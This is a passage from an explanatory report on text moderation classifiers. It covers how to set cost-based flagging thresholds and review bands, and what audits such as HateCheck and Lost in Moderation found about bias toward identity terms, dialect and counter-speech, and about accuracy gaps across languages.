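If a text has a probability p of being harmful, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives the threshold:

threshold = F / (F + M)

The common default threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

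This formula requires calibrated scores. Without them, a deployer can try many thresholds on a labelled sample of its own texts, add up the cost of the misses and false alarms at each one, and choose the one with the lowest total. It can also choose a threshold that meets a target for precision, recall or cost on validation data, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

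The default threshold of 0.5 can be far from the best choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, the F1 of both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. Lek and colleagues found that the smaller ShieldGemma 2B ranked one set of replies well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, yet had an F1 of only 26.2 out of 100 at the default threshold. A deployer that judged the model by that F1 would have rejected it even though its ranking was usable. Scores can also shift between languages, so one threshold may not suit them all.

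Costs affect the choice of model too. Hu compares models by this formula, in which a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ:

cost per text = (1 − h) × false-positive rate + h × λ × miss rate

With 5% of texts harmful, Hu's error rates give these costs:

| Option | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
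| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo makes fewer errors than Qwen, but flagging nothing would make fewer than either. When harm is rare, a scorer is worth using only if a miss matters much more than a false alarm, or if the scorer raises very few false alarms.

The scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris Content Guard's F1 on prompts (88.5 against 88.8), but Ovalle and colleagues found that when each model could flag at most 5% of safe prompts, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful ones, while Iris caught 78.6%.

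### Separate thresholds and a band for review

Missing a threat usually does much more harm than missing a swear word, so the two categories need different thresholds. Detection rates also differ between categories at a shared threshold. Iris caught 61.1% of harmful prompts about chemical weapons but 76.3% of those about cyberattacks. Lowering the threshold for chemical weapons alone would catch more of those prompts without raising false alarms in the other 13 categories. Ovalle and colleagues recommend treating 0.5 as a starting point and allow a separate threshold for each category.

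A deployer with human reviewers can show a reply, block it or send it for review. If a review costs R, a wrongly blocked reply costs F, and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when:

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

Below this band, a miss is so unlikely that checking isn't worthwhile. Above it, the reply is so likely to be harmful that the deployer can block it unseen. With invented costs of $2 for a review and $10 for a wrongly blocked reply, the results are:

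| Category | Cost of a miss | Threshold without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | $100 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.80 |
| Hate | $40 | 0.20 | 0.05–0.80 |
| Profanity | $1 | 0.91 | None |

Reviewing replies for profanity is never worthwhile here, because the deployer loses more by reviewing a reply than by missing profanity in it. If the violence band contains more replies than the reviewers can handle, the deployer can raise its lower edge and accept more misses.

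Review helps only if the scorer's errors are among the texts sent to reviewers. When Hu sent the least confident half of the texts to reviewers, the error rate on the other half was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% on all texts. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the other half was 24.7% because the model made many of its errors with high confidence. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence.

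A badly chosen band can cost more than no review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, calculated costs for about 900 moderation judgments by GPT-4o mini, of which 150 were wrong. Accepting every judgment cost $127. Sending reviewers the 331 judgments with the smallest gap between the two most probable answers cost $132. The team also trained a second model to predict which judgments were wrong, using the answer probabilities, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence, and whether GPT-4o mini had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. This model sent 148 judgments to reviewers and cut the cost to $38. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error they see, and the savings would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where errors are rarer.

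### What an absent flag means

Salesforce warns that a flag of false doesn't rule out toxic language. This is consistent with a high threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful texts through. A text can go unflagged because it is harmless, because its score fell just short of the threshold, because the scorer rated it too low, or because no category covers the harm.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.38 for graphic violence, which is too low to trigger the flag for that category. If the score is calibrated, the image has more than a one-in-three chance of belonging to the category. A deployer that stores only the flag loses this information.

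The false omission rate is the share of unflagged texts that are harmful. In the example with 100,000 replies, the scorer leaves 98,911 unflagged, of which 10 are harmful, so the rate is 0.01%. The rate is low largely because nearly all replies are safe. Even a scorer that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 0.1%. If users were attacking the chatbot and 30% of its replies were harmful, the same scorer would have a false omission rate of about 4%.

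Messoudi and Mansar tested ways of keeping this rate below a chosen limit. Simple methods, such as taking the scores at face value and using the limit as the threshold, exceeded the limit in about half of the cases. Using a statistical test reduced that to 7.8%. For each possible threshold, the test counts the harmful texts among the unflagged ones in a labelled sample. It accepts the threshold only if there would be at most a 10% chance of finding so few when the true rate is at the limit.

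Even if no harmful texts turn up in the sample of unflagged texts, this test needs a sample of 230 to support a limit of 1% on the share that are harmful, and 2,302 to support a limit of 0.1%. If only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, even the larger sample can't show that the scorer does better than flagging nothing. A deployer can get more information from the same amount of labelling by measuring the miss rate on texts known to be harmful.

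## Errors about groups, dialects and indirect hate in English

A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate even when every label in its training data is correct. Abusive comments often mention gay people or Muslims, while harmless comments seldom do. If most of the training texts that contain "gay" are toxic, training can reduce the loss by raising the score of any text that contains the word. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a comment classifier that flagged harmless comments naming a group, even though its developers had checked the labels for accuracy. A second check found that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic.

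### The template test

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this error in a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a sample from the same source were toxic, which gives a rough estimate of how often a comment with the word was toxic:

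0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005 = 0.58, or 58%

The same calculation for "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, gives only 11%.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted 51 identity terms into them. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. Because the sentences differ only in the term, an unbiased classifier should make errors at the same rate for every term. The team added up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate:

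sum over terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles as harmless examples, enough to bring the share of toxic texts for the worst-affected terms down to the average for the whole dataset. They balanced each range of text lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. Nobody had to label the passages, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless.

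The sum of the gaps fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these figures probably cover all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The remedy removed less than a third of the total gap, and only for terms that someone had listed. OpenAI's synthetic sentences about groups and blankets apply the same idea.

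### Dialect and the people who label

Dialect can cause a classifier to make errors even when a text names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans but not limited to them. They trained one classifier on each of two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, and inferred each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. They also tested Perspective, which gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first sentence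 as harmless.

As with the pages deleted from C4, part of this gap may come from how dialect was inferred. Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for white authors. The second classifier's averages for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. These gaps are smaller than those between dialects but still substantial. Reading them as bias means assuming, as the team explicitly does, that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

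Part of the bias came from the labels. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked separate groups of crowdworkers whether each tweet could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers in the first group were "yes", against 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can change the data a classifier learns from, but it doesn't show which labels were right.

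*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' own beliefs related to their ratings. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, and in another, 173 people rated 571 posts between them. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). The paper also reports that these annotators rated AAE posts as more toxic, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The correlation with ratings of racism was only 0.09, and the first study found no significant link with ratings of offensiveness. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a small test of Perspective, its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other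 annotators (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

These dialect results come from 2019 classifiers with a simpler design than BERT, so the rates are weak evidence about a 2026 guard model. But newer systems still have the underlying problem of judging texts by their surface. Shukla and colleagues found in 2025 that Twitch's AutoMod blocked most inoffensive sentences built around sensitive words. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues reported that five open systems, including two current guard models, were mostly worse than native speakers at telling harmful texts from harmless lookalikes in eleven languages.

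### HateCheck

A deployer can't tell from a single accuracy figure which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore built *HateCheck*, a set of functional tests, each of which uses a group of short written cases to check one ability. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to criticise it.

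The result has 29 tests, 18 with hateful cases and 11 with contrast cases. Most cases come from templates that cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each case, and their agreement was almost perfect (kappa 0.93). The team dropped 22 cases where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases. The team also avoided subjects where people disagree about what counts as hate, such as jokes.

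They tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different Twitter dataset, and two commercial services, Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. These are some of the shares of cases that each classified correctly:

| Type of text | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
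| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

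Counter-speech is speech that opposes hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Perspective flagged more than 80% of it. SiftNinja flagged much less, but only because it flagged very little of anything, including only 9% of the hateful cases. Overall, Perspective classified 76.6% of cases correctly, and the BERT classifiers 63.2% and 60.2%. A program that flagged every case would have scored 68.8%, the share of test cases that were hateful.

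All four classifiers almost always recognised harmless swearing, which shows that they can learn to judge how a word is used. Harmless swearing is common in ordinary posts, but harmless uses of slurs are much rarer in training data, and the classifiers seem to have judged these by the word itself. Perspective misclassified all 51 reclaimed uses of three slurs, so its 28.4% accuracy on reclaimed slurs comes entirely from "queer" and "bitch". The test has only 15 to 19 cases for each slur, so the average depends heavily on which slurs it includes.

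For a chatbot, the tests of counter-speech and negation matter more than the test of reclaimed slurs. Chatbots seldom call themselves by a slur, but they often explain why a statement is hateful, and a good explanation may have to quote it. A scorer that fails the first two tests could wrongly flag an assistant for teachers when it answers a question about a racist poster.

### Five commercial services in 2024

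*HateCheck* tested only two services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five with about five million queries, sent between March and August 2024. They tested:

- OpenAI's text-moderation-001, dated March 2023
- Google's Natural Language text moderation, version 2, a PaLM 2 model dated August 2023
- Amazon Comprehend, interface version 2017-11-27
- Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, interface version 1.0
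- Perspective, interface version v1alpha1

Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw gave no dates for the models behind those interfaces. The OpenAI results predate omni-moderation. Microsoft's Content Moderator returned categories such as "offensive" and "sexually suggestive", so its results don't apply to the severity filter Microsoft now offers for language models.

The team used four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts. SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate, meaning hateful statements with no slur, profanity or explicit insult. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate, but a language model wrote part of it. About half of the texts in each dataset were hateful. For each service, the team chose the categories that best fitted the dataset and took the highest score, which should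 have favoured the services. Each cell gives the false-positive rate and then the miss rate:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
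| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The paper's 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that miss rate and the reported false-positive rate would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false-positive rate are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts. The other four services' figures for ToxiGen are consistent.

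All five services missed more hate in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. On HateXplain, each wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset, so Perspective's training data may have included similar texts.

Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful ones. On HateXplain, Google's area under the curve was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so changing the threshold would not fix its errors.

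### Differences between target groups

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC, a measure devised by Dixon and colleagues. The ordinary area under the ROC curve (AUC) for texts about one group can hide bias, because a scorer that rates all of those texts too high may still rank them correctly among themselves. Pinned AUC is calculated on a mix of texts about the group and an equal number from the whole dataset. In an invented example from Dixon and colleagues, a scorer rated all comments about short people too high. Ordinary AUC was 0.93 for comments about tall, average and short people, but pinned AUC was 0.79 for short people and 0.84 for the other two groups.

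These are the results for ToxiGen, as percentages:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black people | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled people | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Women | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish people | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latino people | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
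| Muslims | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

Guessing would score 50. OpenAI's service was the most even across groups, with a range of 11 points, while Google's scores ranged from 41 to 76. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, at least 185 of those flags were wrong. The ranking of services also depends on the dataset. On Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI scored between 72 and 87 across the groups, while Perspective scored between 86 and 98.

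False alarms were most common in texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Hate against disabled people often went undetected, and several services, especially Microsoft's, tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. Some groups have few texts (only 202 about women in ToxiGen, for example), so small differences between cells are unreliable.

### Swapping one word

Comparing error rates between groups has a weakness, because texts about one group may simply be harder to judge. The audit therefore also used perturbation, which changes one word and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The team made 34 pairs of terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They applied these to 25,738 sentence pairs based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 based on real posts from HateXplain, and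 computed:

difference = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term

A negative result means the marginalised term raised the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.06. LGBTQIA+ terms had the most negative results in every service and both sets of sentences, with "gay" averaging −0.24. Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences raised scores more in Amazon's service than in any other. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

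For Asian and Latino people, the differences were small or even positive. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, against 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services were trained on too few toxic examples about these groups, which would also explain the missed hate. Another possible reason is that the word "white" itself raises scores. A comparison with a dominant group can't separate the two explanations, but replacing the group term with a neutral word, such as "tall", would help.

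### Which kinds of language caused the errors

In the last experiment, the team used SHAP to find which words contributed to the mistakes. SHAP hides words in different combinations and estimates how much each one contributes to the score. Terms such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed strongly to false alarms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful text that went undetected.

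Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen by type. These are the main types of false positive:

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur in a non-hateful use | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
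| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. Counter-speech makes up 6% of OpenAI's false positives, but if the service received little counter-speech, it could still have flagged nearly all of it. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, and another 8% to 15% referred to a group by an unfamiliar name or paraphrase.

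The dialect row, the newest evidence here on dialect in commercial services, shows that they still made such errors in 2024. It can't show whether error rates had fallen since 2019.

### How far the results apply to generated text

People don't agree on what counts as hate, so an apparent error in any of these audits may just be a disagreement with the dataset. The audit gives a rough measure of this. The two researchers judged that 10% of OpenAI's false positives were in fact hateful and were unsure about another 13%. They considered 12% of the misses harmless and were unsure about another 18%. Even if all of these were labelling mistakes, more than three-quarters of the false positives and about 70% of the misses would still be errors.

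The dispute therefore makes the exact rates less certain, but it does not explain away the errors. It barely affects the results from *HateCheck*, whose annotators almost always agreed. It affects the word swaps even less, because they need no labels for hate and assume only that "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great" should get the same score. The dispute matters most for the dialect studies, because disagreement between annotators is part of what they measured.

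Another objection is that written test cases are unlike real traffic. The cases in *HateCheck* average nine words, and more than two-thirds are hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test only rules out one weakness. Failing one is more informative, but it doesn't show how often the error will occur in use. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies quote hate to reject it, and its scorer flags 84% of them, as Perspective did in the test. That adds 168 false alarms, compared with 100 harmful replies if one in 1,000 is harmful. A bank's chatbot might quote hate in almost no replies, while a history tutoring chatbot might do so in many more than 200.

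Identity-term errors, at least, also occur in real text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed up the template test with a large set of real comments that people had labelled for references to identity, and used it to look for subtler bias in public models. In the 2024 audit, swapping words in real posts also changed the scores, and by more varied amounts than in templates.

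The most serious objection to applying these findings to output scoring is that nearly all the text studied came from people on social media. Chatbots usually write in standard English, so the dialect results have little bearing on their replies unless a user asks for another style. The results apply much more directly when a deployer also scores prompts, as Salesforce does, because customers write in their own dialects. Reclaimed slurs are also rare in business replies. Neutral mentions of groups are common in both social media posts and chatbot replies, so classifiers probably make those errors on both. A false alarm on social media can silence the writer, while one in a chatbot can deny an answer to a customer who asks, for example, about pension rights for a gay couple.

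There is little direct evidence about these errors on generated text. ToxiGen comes closest, and all five services missed at least a third of its hateful texts. But ToxiGen was designed to contain hate that is hard to detect, and part of the labelling was automatic, so it is a poor guide to how much hate a scorer would miss in a chatbot's everyday output. It does show that commercial scorers can miss fluent, polite-looking hate.

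The other case concerns false alarms. In a 2024 study described by Hartmann and colleagues, Mahomed and colleagues had GPT models write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial portion of them, and it flagged some genres more often than others. Hartmann and colleagues count this as over-flagging, but some flags on accurate synopses of crime dramas may have been correct under OpenAI's broad definition of violence.

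## How accuracy differs between languages

A scorer can work acceptably in English but miss most harmful text in another language that its vendor lists as supported. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3Guard model in 2026, it missed 9% of the implicit hate in English and 63% in Arabic. Four things can cause such gaps: too few labelled examples, training data translated from English, scores that tend to be higher or lower in one language, and text that mixes languages or scripts. These causes often occur together, but they produce different errors and need different fixes.

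### Too few labelled examples

A classifier trained on few labelled texts in a language misses most of that language's slurs, insults and veiled threats. It can also flag harmless texts, because with few harmless examples to learn from, it may treat any sensitive word it recognises as harmful. Sabadin and colleagues cite *AfriHate*, a 2025 collection of hateful and abusive texts in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers, which found that accuracy depended heavily on the language. *AfriHate* also describes both failures in the Global South, where platforms barely moderate some languages and keyword filters remove harmless posts. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of functional tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that classifiers were least accurate in Tagalog and still had trouble detecting implicit hate.

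Multilingual language models reduce the effect of this shortage of labels because they give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. A classifier built on such a model can apply some of what it learned from Hindi labels to Sindhi. In *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), a classifier trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.1 on Sindhi texts, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi.

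Bansal and Mishra, who work for the security company Repello AI, trained their main model, CREST, on 13 languages and say it supports 100. In eleven languages with little data, none of them used in training, the larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. But all the tests outside English were machine translations, so they measured how well the model classifies translated English. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected test about regional norms, CREST's F1 was only 56.8. That test covers different harms, so language alone doesn't explain the drop, but Bansal and Mishra cite the weaker results as a sign of what translated data leaves out.

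Training a classifier on each language seems to keep the accuracy gap small. One model from *IndicGuard* (2026), which covers ten Indian languages and English, had an F1 of 0.84 on prompts in Hindi and Kannada and 0.87 on prompts in English.

### Training data translated from English

Most developers use machine translation to make up for the shortage of training data in languages other than English. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. Of these, 1.47 million were translations, and most of the rest were real conversations with chatbots.

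Training on translated examples greatly improves accuracy in other languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) compared several NVIDIA guard models on tests in nine languages. The model trained only on English had an average F1 of 64.2, while one also trained on translations had 81.7. Using a language model to adapt the examples to each culture before translation raised the average only to 82.8. For India, for instance, a request for jokes about Jews became one about Sardars (Sikh men). But several of the test sets were also translations, which probably favours models trained on translations and understates the value of local material.

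Classifiers trained on translated data miss some harmful text because the data contains few insults that have no English equivalent. Translators can also weaken a threat or refuse to translate it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language. The project's filter once let through a refusal in Swahili as a harmless training example.

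False alarms arise when the translated examples are mostly harmful. In an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful half of the data. The classifier learned that a non-Latin script was itself a sign of danger, and it was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers then translated a harmless counterpart with each harmful example, which solved only part of the problem. These are the released models' error rates on prompts:

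| Language group | 0.8B model: false positives / misses | 4B model: false positives / misses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 16.1% / 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 1.4% | 17.6% / 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% / 2.0% | 17.8% / 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% / 1.0% | 12.7% / 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% / 5.8% | 60.7% / 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 12.0% |

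The group names may be too broad. The overall false-positive rates in *HaloGuard 1.0* match an equally weighted average across the 17 languages in PolyGuard's test set, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The last two rows therefore probably describe only Hindi and Thai. There are no results for the seven African languages in the training data.

The developers' own figures don't support their claim that a shortage of harmful examples in these two groups caused the false alarms. Harmful texts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where false alarms were about as common as in English. Another possible explanation for the many false alarms and few misses is that the model's scores for Hindi and Thai are too high.

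### Scores that run higher in one language

When languages share a threshold, those whose texts are scored too high get more false alarms and fewer misses, while scores that are too low have the opposite effect. If the scorer still ranks texts within a language well, a separate threshold for that language can correct the error.

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scored German as more toxic than other languages. They began with 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries, then compared 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines:

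| Texts | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Random tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 0.075 |
| Random tweets from the other countries | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets in German | 0.132 |
| Vaccine tweets in Italian | 0.026 |
| The German vaccine tweets in English translation | 0.012 |

Comparing tweets with their translations helps test whether German scores are higher only because German speakers write ruder tweets. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German originals scored a median of 0.085 higher than their English translations, while the Italian originals scored 0.006 lower than theirs. The Italian result suggests that machine translation does not generally make tweets sound politer. German also scored higher in summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are seldom rude in any language.

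On average, a platform using Perspective would have moderated about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. This shows that Perspective was inconsistent, but because the scores were not compared with human labels, it does not show how many of the German flags were wrong.

A higher threshold for German would have fixed only part of this. Nogara and colleagues found that more than 10% of the German scores shared a few values, identical to eight decimal places, and no threshold can separate texts with the same score. They ruled out umlauts as the cause because Swedish tweets showed no such pattern, and they found no words that explained it.

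The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and Perspective is about to close, so few deployers will encounter this exact fault. But it may have distorted published research, such as an earlier study that used Perspective to conclude that German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones.

### Mixed languages and scripts

Many people write Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, or switch between their own language and English within a sentence. A model that learned a Hindi insult in Devanagari, the usual script, may not recognise it in Latin letters because the tokens are different. When that happens, the model usually fails to flag the text. Translated training data rarely helps, because translators produce standard text in one language. HaloGuard's developers told their translators never to write Hindi in Latin letters.

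Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers on a set of harmful requests in English and in versions that mixed languages. Perspective's F1 fell from 53.8 in English to 32.5 on the mixed versions, OpenAI's from 82.8 to 74.2, and PolyGuard's from 94.1 to 88.6. Google's fell by only a point, to 82.2. Full translation can lower F1 more than mixing does. On another test set, OpenAI's F1 was 73.3 in English, 68.1 on mixed text and 63.8 on full translations, probably because the scorer could still recognise the English words left in the mixed text.

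The direct remedy is to train classifiers on text as people write it. *BanglaShield* (2026), a classifier for Bengali, was trained on prompts in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in mixed language.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison of both kinds of error. They used the English *HateCheck* and Multilingual HateCheck, a 2022 extension in which native-speaking experts wrote or checked similar cases in ten more languages. For each language, they took 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate and 882 to 973 contrast cases, such as neutral mentions of a group, counter-speech, negated hate and harmless swearing.

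They tested the HurtLex word list, an open toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and the 7B version of PolyGuard. The guard models scored a sample of at least 418 contrast cases per language. Each cell gives the share of harmless cases flagged and then the share of implicit hate missed, in per cent:

| Language | HurtLex | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
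|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
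| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No system kept both its miss rate and its false-positive rate below 20% in any language. PolyGuard caught nearly all the implicit hate in nine languages, but it also flagged about six in ten harmless cases.

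HurtLex had no false positives in Hindi only because its entries, which are in Devanagari, matched none of the test cases. All three guard models also had their lowest false-positive rates in Hindi, but their highest miss rates. In an audit that counted only false positives, four of the five systems would therefore have appeared to treat Hindi speakers best.

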